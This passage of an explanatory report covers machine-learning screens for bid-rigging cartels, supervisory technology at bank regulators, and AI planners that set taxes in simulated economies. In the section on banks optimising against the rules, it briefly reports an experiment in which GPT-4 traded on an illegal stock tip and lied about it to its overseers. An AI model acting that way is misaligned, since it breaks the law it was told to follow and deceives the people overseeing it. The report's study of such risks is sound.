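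The researchers trained each model on three-quarters of the tenders, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. Lasso classified 82% of the test tenders correctly and the combined model 83%. Calling every tender rigged would have been correct for 62%. Lasso flagged 91% of rigged tenders but also 31% of honest ones. When the researchers raised the predicted probability of rigging needed to flag a tender from 50% to 70%, the combined model flagged 80% of rigged tenders and 14% of honest ones.

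The conditions were favourable because every bidder in the cartel periods belonged to the cartel, the firms rigged every tender, and the test tenders came from the same four cartels as the training tenders.

### Why accuracy falls on unfamiliar cartels

Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2025), in *Public procurement cartels*, set a harder test, with 73 proven cartels from seven European countries. They labelled a contract as rigged if a convicted firm won it during the cartel period, and as clean if the same firm won it after the investigation began. This gave them 6,548 rigged and 9,068 clean contracts. With a single cartel for both training and testing, accuracy reached 97%. Across all the cartels it was between about 70% and 84%, depending on how much the test contracts resembled the training data. The figures for their random forest were:

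| Test contracts | Accuracy | Clean contracts wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other contracts of cartels in the training data | 84% | 12% | 0.90 |
| Cartels absent from the training data | 72% | 43% | 0.66 |
| Countries absent from the training data | 69% | 20% | 0.58 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen rigged contract scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. By that measure, the model barely worked in a new country. Its accuracy looks better partly because clean contracts dominate in some countries (90% of the French sample), where a model that seldom flags anything is usually right. Logistic regression, the simplest method tested, was right about 71% of the time in both harder tests, so the forest's flexibility helped very little outside the cartels it had trained on.

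Much of the drop occurs because cartels work differently. Some withhold bids, while others submit many cover bids to imitate competition, so the forest linked both very few and very many bids to collusion. A model trained on one cartel has to recognise only one of these patterns, and it can also use anything else that happened to change in that market when the cartel ended.

The data were also less detailed than the Swiss records. Most of the countries didn't publish the prices of losing bids, so the team couldn't calculate either of the two screens above. It instead used measures such as the number of bids, the final price relative to the buyer's estimate, subcontracting, and how far the first digits of contract prices departed from the pattern usual in large sets of numbers. The labels also contain errors, because court records rarely identified the exact tenders. The team therefore counted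 every contract a convicted firm won during the cartel period as rigged, even if the firm won it fairly.

Even with full bid data, a model trained in one country can fail in another because the tender rules differ. *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels* (Huber, Imhof and Ishii, 2022) tested models trained in Switzerland on tenders from Okinawa, Japan, and vice versa. Okinawa's government rejected bids above an announced maximum price or below a secret minimum, usually 80% of the maximum. Honest bids therefore fell in a narrow band and had a low coefficient of variation, much like rigged bids in Switzerland. A random forest trained in one country performed unacceptably in the other. A combination of six methods did better, with an accuracy of 82% to 87%, but in some cases its accuracy on rigged and on honest tenders differed by about 20 percentage points.

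The researchers then subtracted each country's average from its screens, so that the model detected bids that were unusually close together by local standards. This removed the imbalance and raised accuracy to between 85% and 90%. The remedy is limited because a market's average depends on how many of its tenders are rigged, which an authority entering a new market doesn't know. Fazekas and colleagues also tried centring their indicators by country, but this didn't change their results.

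### What a flag is worth

All these tests used samples in which rigged contracts were common. In an ordinary market they are probably much rarer, which changes what a flag means. Suppose firms have rigged 500 of 10,000 tenders, and a tool is right 80% of the time on both kinds. It flags 400 rigged tenders and 1,900 of the 9,500 honest ones. Of its 2,300 flags, 400 are correct, a precision of about 17%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of tenders that are rigged, $r$ the share of rigged tenders the tool flags and $f$ the share of honest tenders it flags, then

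$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Fazekas and colleagues report a precision of 80.5% on familiar cartels, but about 40% of the contracts in that test were rigged. If the error rates stayed the same and 5% of contracts were rigged, precision would be about 24%. The CMA assumes a rate of 2% when it estimates what bid rigging costs British taxpayers. At that rate, the precision of the 80% tool falls below 8%.

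The base rate also casts doubt on an estimate of how widespread collusion is. Fazekas and colleagues applied their model to 3.3 million contracts and concluded that about a third went to firms engaging in potentially collusive behaviour. They consider this estimate roughly in line with other research, and the CMA cites it in its case for more screening. But 42% of the labelled contracts were rigged, and the average risk score across the 3.3 million was 44%. A model that separates unfamiliar contracts poorly will give them scores near the share of rigged contracts in its training data, even if few of them are rigged. The scores may still help to rank markets, but they are weak evidence of how common collusion is.

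A screen with low precision can still be useful. In the example, an investigator who starts from the flags finds a rigged tender more than three times as often as one who picks at random. Cartels also last for years, so flags should cluster. Huber and Imhof suggest that an authority might open an investigation when the model flags more than half the tenders in a market over some period, and look more closely first when the share is between 20% and 50%. If errors were independent, an honest market with 40 tenders would produce about eight false flags and almost never 20. But errors are often correlated. A rule like Okinawa's maximum price compresses the bids in every tender in the market, so investigators have to rule out innocent causes that the flagged tenders share.

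COMCO did this kind of work in the Swiss district of See-Gaster, and the OECD credits a screen with opening the case. The two screens gave inconclusive results at first, probably because only some firms rigged only some tenders, and honest bids blurred the pattern. Officials then picked out the tenders with a low coefficient of variation and a high relative distance, and looked for firms that repeatedly bid in them together. They checked whether those tenders were in one area, then tested the firms' bids for rotation. COMCO opened an investigation in April 2013 and found evidence of the cartel in raids. In 2016 it fined eight firms a total of about 5 million francs for collusion between 2002 and 2009.

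The raids were necessary because a flag can justify an inquiry but can't prove a violation. Firms may match each other's prices without any agreement, which is legal in most jurisdictions, or react to the same change in costs. Opening an investigation also requires less evidence than finding an infringement. A Mexican case came unusually close to proof by statistics alone. The authority there found that winning prices for insulin and intravenous solutions were identical, that the winners rotated, and that prices fell when a new competitor arrived. Mexico's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2015. But the authority also had evidence that the companies had communicated, and the buyer's complaint had started the case.

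### Bidding around a known screen

Most screens come from published research, so a cartel can learn how they work. If the cartel in the rigged tender above keeps its winning bid at 1,060 but changes its cover bids to 1,070, 1,150, 1,230 and 1,310, the coefficient of variation rises to 9.2% and the relative distance falls to 0.10. The two-screen model then gives a 6% probability of collusion, lower than for the honest tender, although the buyer overpays by the same amount as before.

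This disguise has drawbacks for the cartel. The second bid is within 1% of the winner's, so it could win on quality, and cartels leave a gap to prevent that. The highest bid is 24% above the winner's, which a buyer might find odd. Fazekas and colleagues add that more elaborate schemes require more communication between the firms, which creates more chances of exposure. The OECD goes further, arguing that firms could shield themselves completely only by not raising prices at all. That may be true if the tools used against them include good price comparisons, but the altered bids show that it isn't true of the two screens here.

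An authority can also use more screens. The Danish authority's Bid Viewer compares how often a firm wins with how often it should win given the number of competitors. Brazil's Cérebro searches bid documents for shared wording and file metadata. The OECD reports that Huber and Imhof's models stayed above 80% accuracy even without their two strongest screens. This suggests that the screens overlap enough to partly make up for one another, but the Swiss firms weren't trying to evade any of them, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the models would detect cartels that deliberately disguise their bids.

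Fazekas and colleagues recommend retraining models on the latest investigations. This helps against cartels that the authority catches by other means, but a cartel that evades detection altogether never becomes a training example, just as tax errors that nobody examines never enter the IRS's records. Screening older bids is more promising, because firms submitted them before they knew about the screen and can't change them now.

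Authorities disagree about how much to reveal about their screens. Some keep them secret, for the same reason that the IRS hides its selection criteria, while others publicize them to scare cartels into stopping or confessing. Authorities rarely publish success rates, and arguments about how cartels adapt rest mostly on reasoning rather than data. The best guess is that publicity quickly weakens simple screens and makes collusion harder, but doesn't end it.

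### Competition authorities' tools

South Korea has openly used a screening system, the Bid Rigging Indicator Analysis System (BRIAS), since 2006, and it has continued to produce cases. At first it gave so many tenders high scores that officials struggled to choose among them, and the authority had revised it by 2018. The OECD counts 16 cases that the authority investigated with BRIAS and penalised between 2007 and 2021, 13 of them in 2018 or later. The CMA gives a lower figure of ten cases that the system helped to identify over the past eight years.

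Britain's first attempt to screen tenders for bid-rigging failed. In 2017 the CMA released an app that let public buyers run twelve tests on their own tenders. Its designers set the weights from theory, and because each buyer used a separate copy, the CMA had no central record it could use to improve them. It withdrew the app in January 2020. The CMA runs its new Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool (BRIT) in-house and has tried it on data from bodies including the work, education and justice departments. In September 2026 it reported that these pilots had begun to generate live enforcement leads, but it named no resulting case. Britain still doesn't collect losing bids centrally, so each pilot depends on whatever data a department has kept.

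Spain's authority built its own database, including losing bids, and a tool called BRAVA that reportedly classifies at least 90% of cases correctly. That figure doesn't measure how many of BRAVA's flags are right. The authority is now developing an AI agent, ATENEA, to interpret the flags. The CMA credits Brazil's Cérebro with launching an investigation into 14 companies that bid for firefighting contracts. In the OECD's account of a fire-protection case that also involved 14 companies, a buyer first noticed that two bidders had given the same email address. The Brazilian authority then ran screens, and the results persuaded a judge to authorise raids on the companies. Brazilian judges usually grant such warrants only after a cartel member has confessed.

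Pakistan's system isn't in use yet. The chairman of its competition commission told Arab News that staff had finished the initial design and testing of the Bid-Rigging Detection System and were connecting it to procurement authorities and the company register. The register link could help identify apparent rivals that share an owner. He promised that the commission would independently verify every alert.

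More agencies have begun to publish error rates. Schrepel and Ribera Martinez (2026), in *Computational Antitrust Worldwide*, gathered reports from 30 authorities. Some included precision, recall (the share of rigged tenders caught) and false-positive rates, which earlier editions almost never did. They also found that lack of access to data limits the tools more than technique does. Germany's economics ministry adopted a draft law in June 2026 that would let the Federal Cartel Office screen procurement data without prior suspicion, and Ireland is preparing a bill to give its authority access to such data.

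## Supervising banks with machine learning

Bank supervisors check that each bank can absorb losses and repay depositors, and that it follows the rules. Depositors can't check this themselves, and a bank's managers may favour risks that are profitable until they go wrong. Supervisors study the figures and documents banks submit, examine their books on site, and can order a bank to correct its accounts or hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. They can demand almost any record a bank keeps, unlike cartel offices, which often lack the bids they need. Their harder task is working out what the records mean. Suptech, short for supervisory technology, means the data tools supervisors use in this work.

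### From loan records to an order

The Central Bank of Brazil's checks on bank lending show each step from data to order. Every month, banks file details of their loans with its credit registry. The central bank uses machine learning to improve the quality of this data, the subject of a case study by Masunda, Peixoto and Pereira (2025), *Leveraging Machine Learning to Enhance Credit Data Quality*. For each borrower, analysts then calculate two ratios over six months:

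$$\text{cash performance}=\frac{\text{net cash received}}{\text{cash due}},\qquad \text{liquidity performance}=\frac{\text{net cash received}}{\text{largest loan balance}}$$

Net cash is what the borrower paid minus any new money the bank lent it. Suppose a firm owed 600,000 reais over the six months and paid 570,000, but the bank lent it another 540,000. The firm paid 95% of what it owed, but its net payment was only 30,000 reais, so its cash performance is 5%. The bank may be lending the firm the money for its repayments, which stops a bad loan from showing up as overdue.

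Borrowers with low ratios go on the list for examiners, who review their files at the bank. If the examiners confirm that a loan is bad, they compare the bank's provision (the amount it has set aside for losses) with the required minimum. A bank that falls short has to set aside more, which reduces its capital. In June 2019, Brazilian banks' provisions equalled 18.2% of their equity, so raising provisions by half would have reduced equity by about 9%.

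The ratios are simple arithmetic, but a model can also learn from examiners' findings. In an experiment with Brazilian data, one random forest was trained on past examinations and another on the ratings banks gave their own loans. On a real bank's loans, the forest trained on examinations did consistently better. This result supports having an outside supervisor, but both models were tested against another of the central bank's examinations, which gave an advantage to the model trained on examiners' judgements.

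### Summaries and judgements

Supervisors also read a great deal of text. *Suptech tools for prudential supervision and their use during the pandemic* (2021), from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, counted 71 tools in 20 jurisdictions. More than half of the tools mainly assessed qualitative information.

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. One of its tools, Athena, translates and analyses supervisory documents, according to PostTrade 360's *Harnessing AI to make better human supervisors*. Another, Heimdall, reads the thousands of applications the ECB receives for approval of bank directors.

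Some tools assess compliance as well as reading documents. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) describes one that an unnamed authority built for the yearly compliance reports of payment firms. The firms' external auditors write these reports, which arrive in formats ranging from scanned pages to slides. Software converts them to text, and a language model summarises each report by topic and rates how well the firm complies. Supervisors use the results to decide which firms to examine next and which should face enforcement.

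A summary saves reading time, while a rating is a judgement about the firm. A mistaken good rating can go unnoticed if nobody checks it. A summary can also hide a problem by leaving out the one sentence that would have worried an experienced reader.

Another authority is developing a tool for recovery plans, which set out how a large bank would rescue itself in a crisis. The tool checks whether a plan contains the required elements, classifies them, gives reasons and lists points for further review. A supervisor makes the final assessment. This division of labour is sensible because software can find a paragraph about selling a subsidiary much more easily than it can judge whether anyone would buy it in a crisis.

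### How many supervisors use these tools

Prenio surveyed 42 authorities between January and March 2025. Thirty-two were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI (mostly language models) for supervision, but only 12 had tools in use. Those tools mainly drafted, edited, translated and summarised documents. Tools that assess whether a bank's documents comply with the rules were mostly still experimental. Most of the 12 authorities with tools in use let supervisors choose whether to use them, and only one had a tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process. All 42 belonged to a network for sharing experience with supervisory technology, so adoption elsewhere was probably lower.

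A broader survey followed between October 2025 and January 2026. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) drew on 628 organisations, including 130 central banks and other financial regulators, and covered older machine learning as well as language models. About 20% of the regulators were using AI widely, 33% were piloting it, and 48% were still exploring it or barely using it. The figures for particular tasks were lower:

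| Regulators' task | Answers | Fully deployed | In pilot or development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance and misconduct detection | 74 | 7 | 16 |
| Supervision and inspection processes | 108 | 5 | 21 |
| Solvency and liquidity risk | 89 | 5 | 10 |

Participation was voluntary and respondents assessed themselves, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. The two surveys used different questions and covered different groups, so comparing them can't show how fast adoption grew.

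Neither survey measured whether the tools improve supervision, and the authorities rarely seem to check. *Peering through the hype* (Prenio, 2024) reports an earlier survey of 32 authorities, in which 53% had at least one suptech tool that was indispensable to their work. Among those that assessed whether a tool had succeeded, almost all looked at how much staff used it, and only a small minority counted the problems the tool had found. Supervisors may well be saving time, but there is little evidence that they are catching weak banks earlier.

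### The same models on both sides

In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada predicted that banks and their supervisors would end up buying analysis from the same few companies. If a bank takes a risk because its model misses the danger, a supervisor with the same model will probably miss it too.

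A little probability shows how much this matters. Suppose the bank's model and the supervisor's model each miss a share $m$ of dangerous loans, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a given loan is

$$P(\text{both miss})=m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

If the bank's model and the supervisor's model each miss 10% of dangerous loans and their errors are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous loans get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, 5.5% do. If the errors are identical, 10% do, and the supervisor's check adds nothing to the bank's own. In lecture slides from August 2026, Danielsson adds that supervisors may mistake agreement between banks for evidence that all is well, when the banks agree only because they use the same model.

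The Cambridge survey suggests that the overlap in suppliers is already large. Of the 615 organisations that answered the question, 69% used OpenAI's models, including 76% of financial firms and 48% of regulators. But the question covered only which providers an organisation used, and many used several. A supervisor that drafts emails with ChatGPT still forms its own view of a bank's liquidity. The figures therefore show that many firms and regulators share a supplier, but not that they share blind spots. Most regulators couldn't currently tell whether they do, since only 5% collected data on market correlations driven by AI, and 57% had no plans to start within two years.

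Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities use different models from the banks they supervise and consult several vendors on important questions. This is difficult even with open-weight models, which authorities can download and run privately. Danielsson points out that developers train these on much the same data as the leading commercial models. He names the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model, as the exception among authorities. A second model is useful only if it makes different mistakes, so a supervisor should test both on past bank failures before treating their results as independent.

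### Banks that optimise against the rules

The rules for individual banks are public and change slowly, which makes them a good target for optimisation. The liquidity coverage ratio, an international standard, requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of such assets and must repay €10 billion on day 25. Its ratio is 100%. If it persuades lenders of €4 billion to accept repayment on day 31 instead, the ratio rises to 167%, although the bank must still repay that €4 billion six days later.

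A bank's portfolio might pass a stress test, which simulates a crisis, while the underlying risk stays the same. Danielsson's slides call this "adversarial compliance". Bankers could find such portfolios without AI, but Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) worry that AI makes this much easier, and software can search through far more combinations than a bank's staff could. The bank breaks no rule, so the supervisor may have no violation to detect.

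Banks can also game supervisors' tools, just as cartels can adapt their bids to a known screen. A Brazilian bank that knew the cash ratios could lend new money to a struggling borrower's sister company, which would pass it to the borrower. Banks also get more feedback than cartels, because supervisors question them year after year. Each bank accumulates a record of which loans attracted attention and could train a model on it.

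The argument rests more on incentives and past episodes than on documented cases of AI evading a supervisor. Before the 2008 crisis, some banks reported capital levels that gave no sign they were about to fail, and they did so without modern AI. Danielsson and Uthemann also cite an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal stock tip. The model traded on the tip and lied about it to its overseers. The experiment is good evidence that instructing a model to obey the law may not be enough, but it doesn't show how often banks' systems exploit gaps in the rules.

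### Few crises to learn from

Danielsson and Uthemann are optimistic about using AI for the routine supervision of individual banks but pessimistic about using it to prevent system-wide crises. They judge each task by six criteria: how much data exists, how much the rules change, how clear the objectives are, who has authority to decide, whether anyone can be held responsible, and how bad a mistake would be.

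| Task | Data | Rule changes | Objectives | Who decides | Responsibility | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, compliance and consumer protection | Ample | Very low | Clear | One body | Mostly clear | Small |
| Risk management at individual banks | Ample | Very low | Mostly clear | One body | Clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Partial | Clear | Mostly one body | Mostly clear | Moderate |
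| Failure of a large bank | Rare | Full | Complex | Several bodies | Often unclear | Severe |
| Global financial crisis | Very rare or none | Full | Complex and conflicting | Several, across borders | Unclear even afterwards | Very severe |

A typical OECD country is in a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, so a model has few examples to learn from, and each crisis differs in its details. In 2008 the main damage came through bundles of risky mortgages, and the authorities only found out afterwards which data would have revealed it. Banks also behave differently under stress. Danielsson's rule of thumb is that they pursue profit on 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the other. Supervisors may come to trust a model because it performs well on the 999 days, even though it may be unreliable in a crisis.

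### The risk of being slow

Danielsson is just as critical of supervisors who leave AI alone. When a shock hits, each bank must choose whether to keep lending or sell and withdraw, and those that sell first get the best prices. When the investment fund Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved early and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura were slower and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) used a game-theoretic model in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe. A run that once took days could be over in hours, before a central bank's committee has met.

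Slow help can also cause the run. In a much simpler version of the problem than theirs, selling now costs a bank $c$, while staying costs it $L$ if official help comes too late. If help arrives in time with probability $p$, staying is cheaper when

$$(1-p)L<c$$

If selling costs €5 million and being caught in a crisis costs €50 million, a bank should stay only if it is more than 90% sure that help will come in time. A bank whose software predicts that the authorities will take three days to act will sell, even if a prompt promise of help would have persuaded every bank to stay.

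Prenio (2024) points out that suptech can't make supervisors more willing to act. If officials have already spotted a weak bank but hesitate to confront its managers, another alert will make little difference. Danielsson also acknowledges that people's views vary more than those of identical models, so people are less likely to all sell at once.

### Acting without a person's approval

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) envisage AI that advises banks on routine compliance, recommends action to supervisors and eventually makes some supervisory decisions itself. People would oversee it closely at first and less as they came to trust it. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), they call for direct links through which a supervisor's AI could query banks' AI and test how it would respond to a shock. They also propose automated facilities that could release cash while banks' systems are still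 calculating whether to join a run. These facilities would have far fewer powers than a supervisor, but they would commit public money without an official approving each loan.

A World Bank summary in the Cambridge report describes a consensus among authorities in emerging and developing economies that AI should support supervisors' judgement and that supervisors must keep the final say. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that supervisors will keep it in practice. If a system offers officials one sensible option and one disastrous one, they have little choice, and after years of relying on it they may be unable to work without it. This is a good reason to limit what the system does, but a weak reason to add formal power to its practical influence.

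Their position also seems contradictory, since they want automation in a crisis, which is when they trust AI least. Separating speed from judgement resolves this. A central bank could decide in advance to lend up to a fixed amount, against listed collateral, whenever a particular measure of market stress crosses a threshold. The facility would lend within seconds, without needing a model to classify the crisis.

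An automatic action is safe only if its mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, because even a simple trigger will make some. If a crisis begins once in 43 years, or about every 10,750 trading days, a trigger that is wrong on only 0.1% of ordinary days would still cause about 11 false alarms per crisis. Eleven unnecessary short-term loans would do little harm if they were well secured and priced above the market rate, but eleven unnecessary bank closures would be a catastrophe, and the first might well start a panic.

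Banks must also be unable to profit from triggering the automatic lending. If cash arrives whenever the stress measure crosses a threshold, a bank has less reason to keep its own, and its software might learn to push the measure over that threshold. Fees and limits on each bank's borrowing would reduce the temptation. Where a model makes the decision, the supervisor would need to know the model's error rate on banks picked at random as well as on those it flagged, and to know that it doesn't miss the same risks the banks miss.

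Someone must be able to stop the system before it does serious damage, so the authority must keep staff who can do the work while it is off. A named official must answer for the system's actions, and a bank needs reasons it can challenge in court. These safeguards matter more for a machine than for a single supervisor, because an authority that uses one model for every decision can repeat the same mistake at every bank.

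An automatic request to a bank to correct an inconsistent report could meet these conditions now. Preset emergency lending might meet them after careful testing. Orders to raise provisions or close a bank don't meet them, because they depend on contested judgements and can do irreversible harm. Tests would have to include crises that haven't happened yet. One model is the Bank of England's 2024 system-wide exercise, in which firms could change their strategies as a simulated shock unfolded. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest building on it.

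## Setting taxes and interest rates in simulated economies

A government can rarely test an income tax before imposing it, because it can't easily give half the country a different tax schedule. By the time the effects are clear, people have already paid. Researchers can instead apply a tax or an interest rate to artificial people in a simulated economy and observe how they respond. Software can then search thousands of possible policies for the best one, which is optimisation rather than prediction.

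Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to repeat the actions that earned more. It trains without examples of correct decisions, so what it learns depends heavily on how its designers define the reward.

### Workers, houses and a planner

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), a project of the software company Salesforce, is the best-known early example. Four or ten simulated workers move around a grid, gathering wood and stone. They can trade these materials for coins or use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the worker's fixed building skill. Moving, gathering, trading and building all require labour. After enough practice, the less skilled workers gather and sell materials while the most skilled one buys them and builds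 houses, although nobody programmed these roles.

Each worker tries to maximise a utility that rises with coins and falls with labour:

$$u_{i,t}=\frac{C_{i,t}^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}-L_{i,t},\qquad \eta>0$$

Here $C_{i,t}$ is the number of coins worker $i$ has at step $t$, $L_{i,t}$ is the labour they have done so far, and $\eta$ sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. If $\eta$ were 0.5, another 44 coins would be worth 4 units of labour to a worker with 100 coins, but about 2.1 to one with 400.

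A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year a planner, which is also a neural network, sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year the simulation collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers. The planner receives data on prices, trades and incomes but not on the workers' skill, much as a real tax authority has records of people's earnings but not of their earning potential.

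The workers and the planner learn at the same time, and each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. This makes training unstable, so Zheng and colleagues had to stage it. The workers first practise for 50 million steps without taxes, while the penalty for labour rises gradually to its full level. If the full penalty applied from the start, untrained workers would be penalised for a lot of effort that earned nothing, and would learn to stand still. The researchers then introduce taxes under a cap that rises slowly. The planner's rates are highly random at first, so that the workers learn to cope with many different schedules, and the planner begins to optimise only at roughly 30 million steps. When it started too early, it failed to improve, partly because it was reacting to workers who hadn't yet learned to behave sensibly.

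### A goal that ignores the richest worker

In one set of experiments the planner maximised equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the sum of all coins, and equality comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality based on the differences between every pair of people:

$$\text{gini}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|C_i-C_j|}{2N\sum_i C_i},\qquad \text{eq}=1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{gini},\qquad \text{prod}=\sum_i C_i$$

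Equality is 1 when all $N$ workers have the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything. The product sounds like an even-handed compromise, but two invented economies show that it takes a strong position:

| Coins of the four workers | Productivity | Gini | Equality | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 140 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 66.7 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 66.7 |

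The second economy is the first with 100 coins taken from the richest worker and thrown away. Nobody gains, total income halves, and the score stays the same. This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. If $C_{(1)}$ is the poorest worker's coins and $C_{(N)}$ the richest's, the objective simplifies to

$$\text{eq}\times\text{prod}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{2(N-k)}{N-1}\,C_{(k)}$$

With four workers, the formula gives a coin a weight of 2 if it belongs to the poorest worker, 1.33 if it belongs to the second poorest, 0.67 for the second richest and 0 for the richest. The richest worker therefore raises the planner's score only by paying tax and by buying wood and stone from the others. The formula also leaves out labour, so ten coins earned through exhausting work count as much as ten earned easily.

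These weights are a political choice that someone could defend, but even optimising them perfectly does not justify them. Zheng and colleagues also tried a second goal, an average of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to those with low incomes. This goal takes labour into account and gives the richest worker some weight. In the larger economy with ten workers, the two goals led the planner to different tax schedules.

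### Results against other tax systems

The planner's main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal rate, meaning the tax on the next coin earned, at each income $z$:

$$\tau(z)=\frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}$$

$G(z)$ is the weight the government gives to people with incomes above $z$, $a(z)$ depends on the shape of the income distribution, and $e(z)$ is the elasticity, which measures how strongly income responds when people keep more of it. In a simple economy where 100 workers each chose once how much to work, the trained planner arrived at almost the same rates as the formula. The formula is optimal in that economy, so the comparison was a useful check on the method.

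In the building game with four workers, the planner beat the Saez formula by 12% on equality times productivity and by 8% on weighted utility. With ten workers, it won by 8.6% and 2%. The researchers also tested a free market without taxes and a version of the 2018 US federal schedule. The free market always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality. The planner beat the US schedule on both goals in all six versions of the game, except that one difference in equality times productivity wasn't statistically significant. An earlier version of the work, also called *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), reported a 16% gain over Saez. It also reported 47% higher equality and 11% lower productivity than in the free market.

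Saez's formula did worse because it treats each person's response to tax as independent of everyone else's. In the four-worker game, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins directly affects only the most skilled worker, who then buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the poorest workers lose income although their own tax rate hasn't changed. A standard regression estimated the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. If $G$ were 0.4 and $a$ were 2, an elasticity of 0.87 would give a tax rate of 26%, and an elasticity of 3 would give 9%. Zheng and colleagues used the better value, so their comparison was fair to the formula.

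The researchers said they couldn't give an intuitive reason for the planner's own tax schedules. In the four-worker game, the planner taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and the brackets on either side most lightly. The rates also changed when the researchers moved the wood and stone or put different workers near them. A schedule this sensitive to the map is unlikely to suit a real country, and a finance minister would struggle to defend it.

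The workers also learned to game the tax. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while one who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays only 60. High earners in the simulation discovered this on their own and alternated between high and low incomes under the planner's rates and Saez's. They didn't under the US schedule, where rates rise with income and uneven earnings are taxed more. The simulated workers couldn't hide income, so this wasn't evasion. The gaming reduced the planner's revenue, which was still higher than under the other schedules.

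### Tests with people

Only the 2020 version includes tests with human players. The researchers recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of four. The groups played five-minute rounds under the four tax systems in random order. Each player earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their coins and labour. The researchers removed trading because they couldn't find an easy-to-use interface for it. They also made moving and gathering free, and divided the bracket limits by three because people earned less than the trained software.

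The AI tax schedule did about as well as the Saez and US schedules on equality multiplied by productivity, and only its lead over the free market was statistically significant (51 rounds). It beat all three on welfare weighted towards the poorest players (60 rounds).

This is encouraging for a schedule that no person had designed, but the tests have two weaknesses. The researchers dropped 14 of 125 rounds because the group earned fewer than 1,000 coins, apparently often because of connection problems. A bad tax can also reduce earnings by discouraging work, so dropping these rounds could remove some of the evidence against a schedule. The tests also used a single fixed schedule, whereas the 16% gain in simulation came from a planner that could change its rates every year, so it is unknown whether that gain would hold with people.

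Some people also blocked others from reaching the wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers hadn't done. Zheng and colleagues did not endorse the schedule for real economies, and in 2022 they still described their results as a first step.

### Language models as taxpayers

The workers in the AI Economist start untrained and weigh only coins against effort. Newer simulations replace them with language models that play particular people. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 workers whose skills match US census data. Each has a short biography. One, for example, is a 32-year-old founder who works more than 60 hours a week and resents high taxes. The workers choose their hours, and a language model acting as planner adjusts the rates in the seven US tax brackets.

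The planner's schedule raised social welfare by 93% compared with actual US rates. A Saez-style schedule, which the researchers found by making small changes to the planner's result, raised it by 114%. Karten and colleagues write in their abstract that their method improves on Saez, but these figures contradict that. The Saez schedule also did better in a simpler test with three brackets.

The 93% gain also needs careful interpretation, because workers in that experiment who were dissatisfied with the taxes could lose half their utility. If every worker started out dissatisfied and the planner satisfied them all, welfare would double without anyone earning more. For one representative worker, the final tax schedule removed almost the whole penalty. Much of the gain may therefore come from matching taxes to the opinions in the biographies.

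Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner each year. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare shifted suddenly or gradually with each new tax schedule. No rule required the workers to exploit a minority, but they were language models trained on a great deal of text about majority rule, so they may have been reproducing patterns from that text. The same behaviour in workers that had learned from scratch would be stronger evidence that it arose from the simulation itself.

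*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to play 50 households and their government over 120 months. The government's goal was again equality times productivity, and from about month 40 it scored higher than Saez's formula, the US schedule and a free market. However, the free market had the lowest productivity of the four and unemployment above 10%, whereas in the AI Economist it always had the highest productivity. *TaxAgent* measured productivity by households' average wealth and let wages and prices respond to spending, which may partly explain the difference. Still, the two simulations give opposite answers about whether taxes reduce output. Until researchers know which economy is closer to the real one, a planner's success in either simulation is little evidence about real taxes.

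### Predicting the Federal Reserve

Researchers have used language models to imitate the committees that set interest rates at central banks. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the US Federal Reserve's main interest rate. One copy reads market prices, another drafts three options, and three act as committee members with different outlooks who debate and vote. The best version of the system correctly predicted 93.75% of the committee's decisions in 2023 and 2024.

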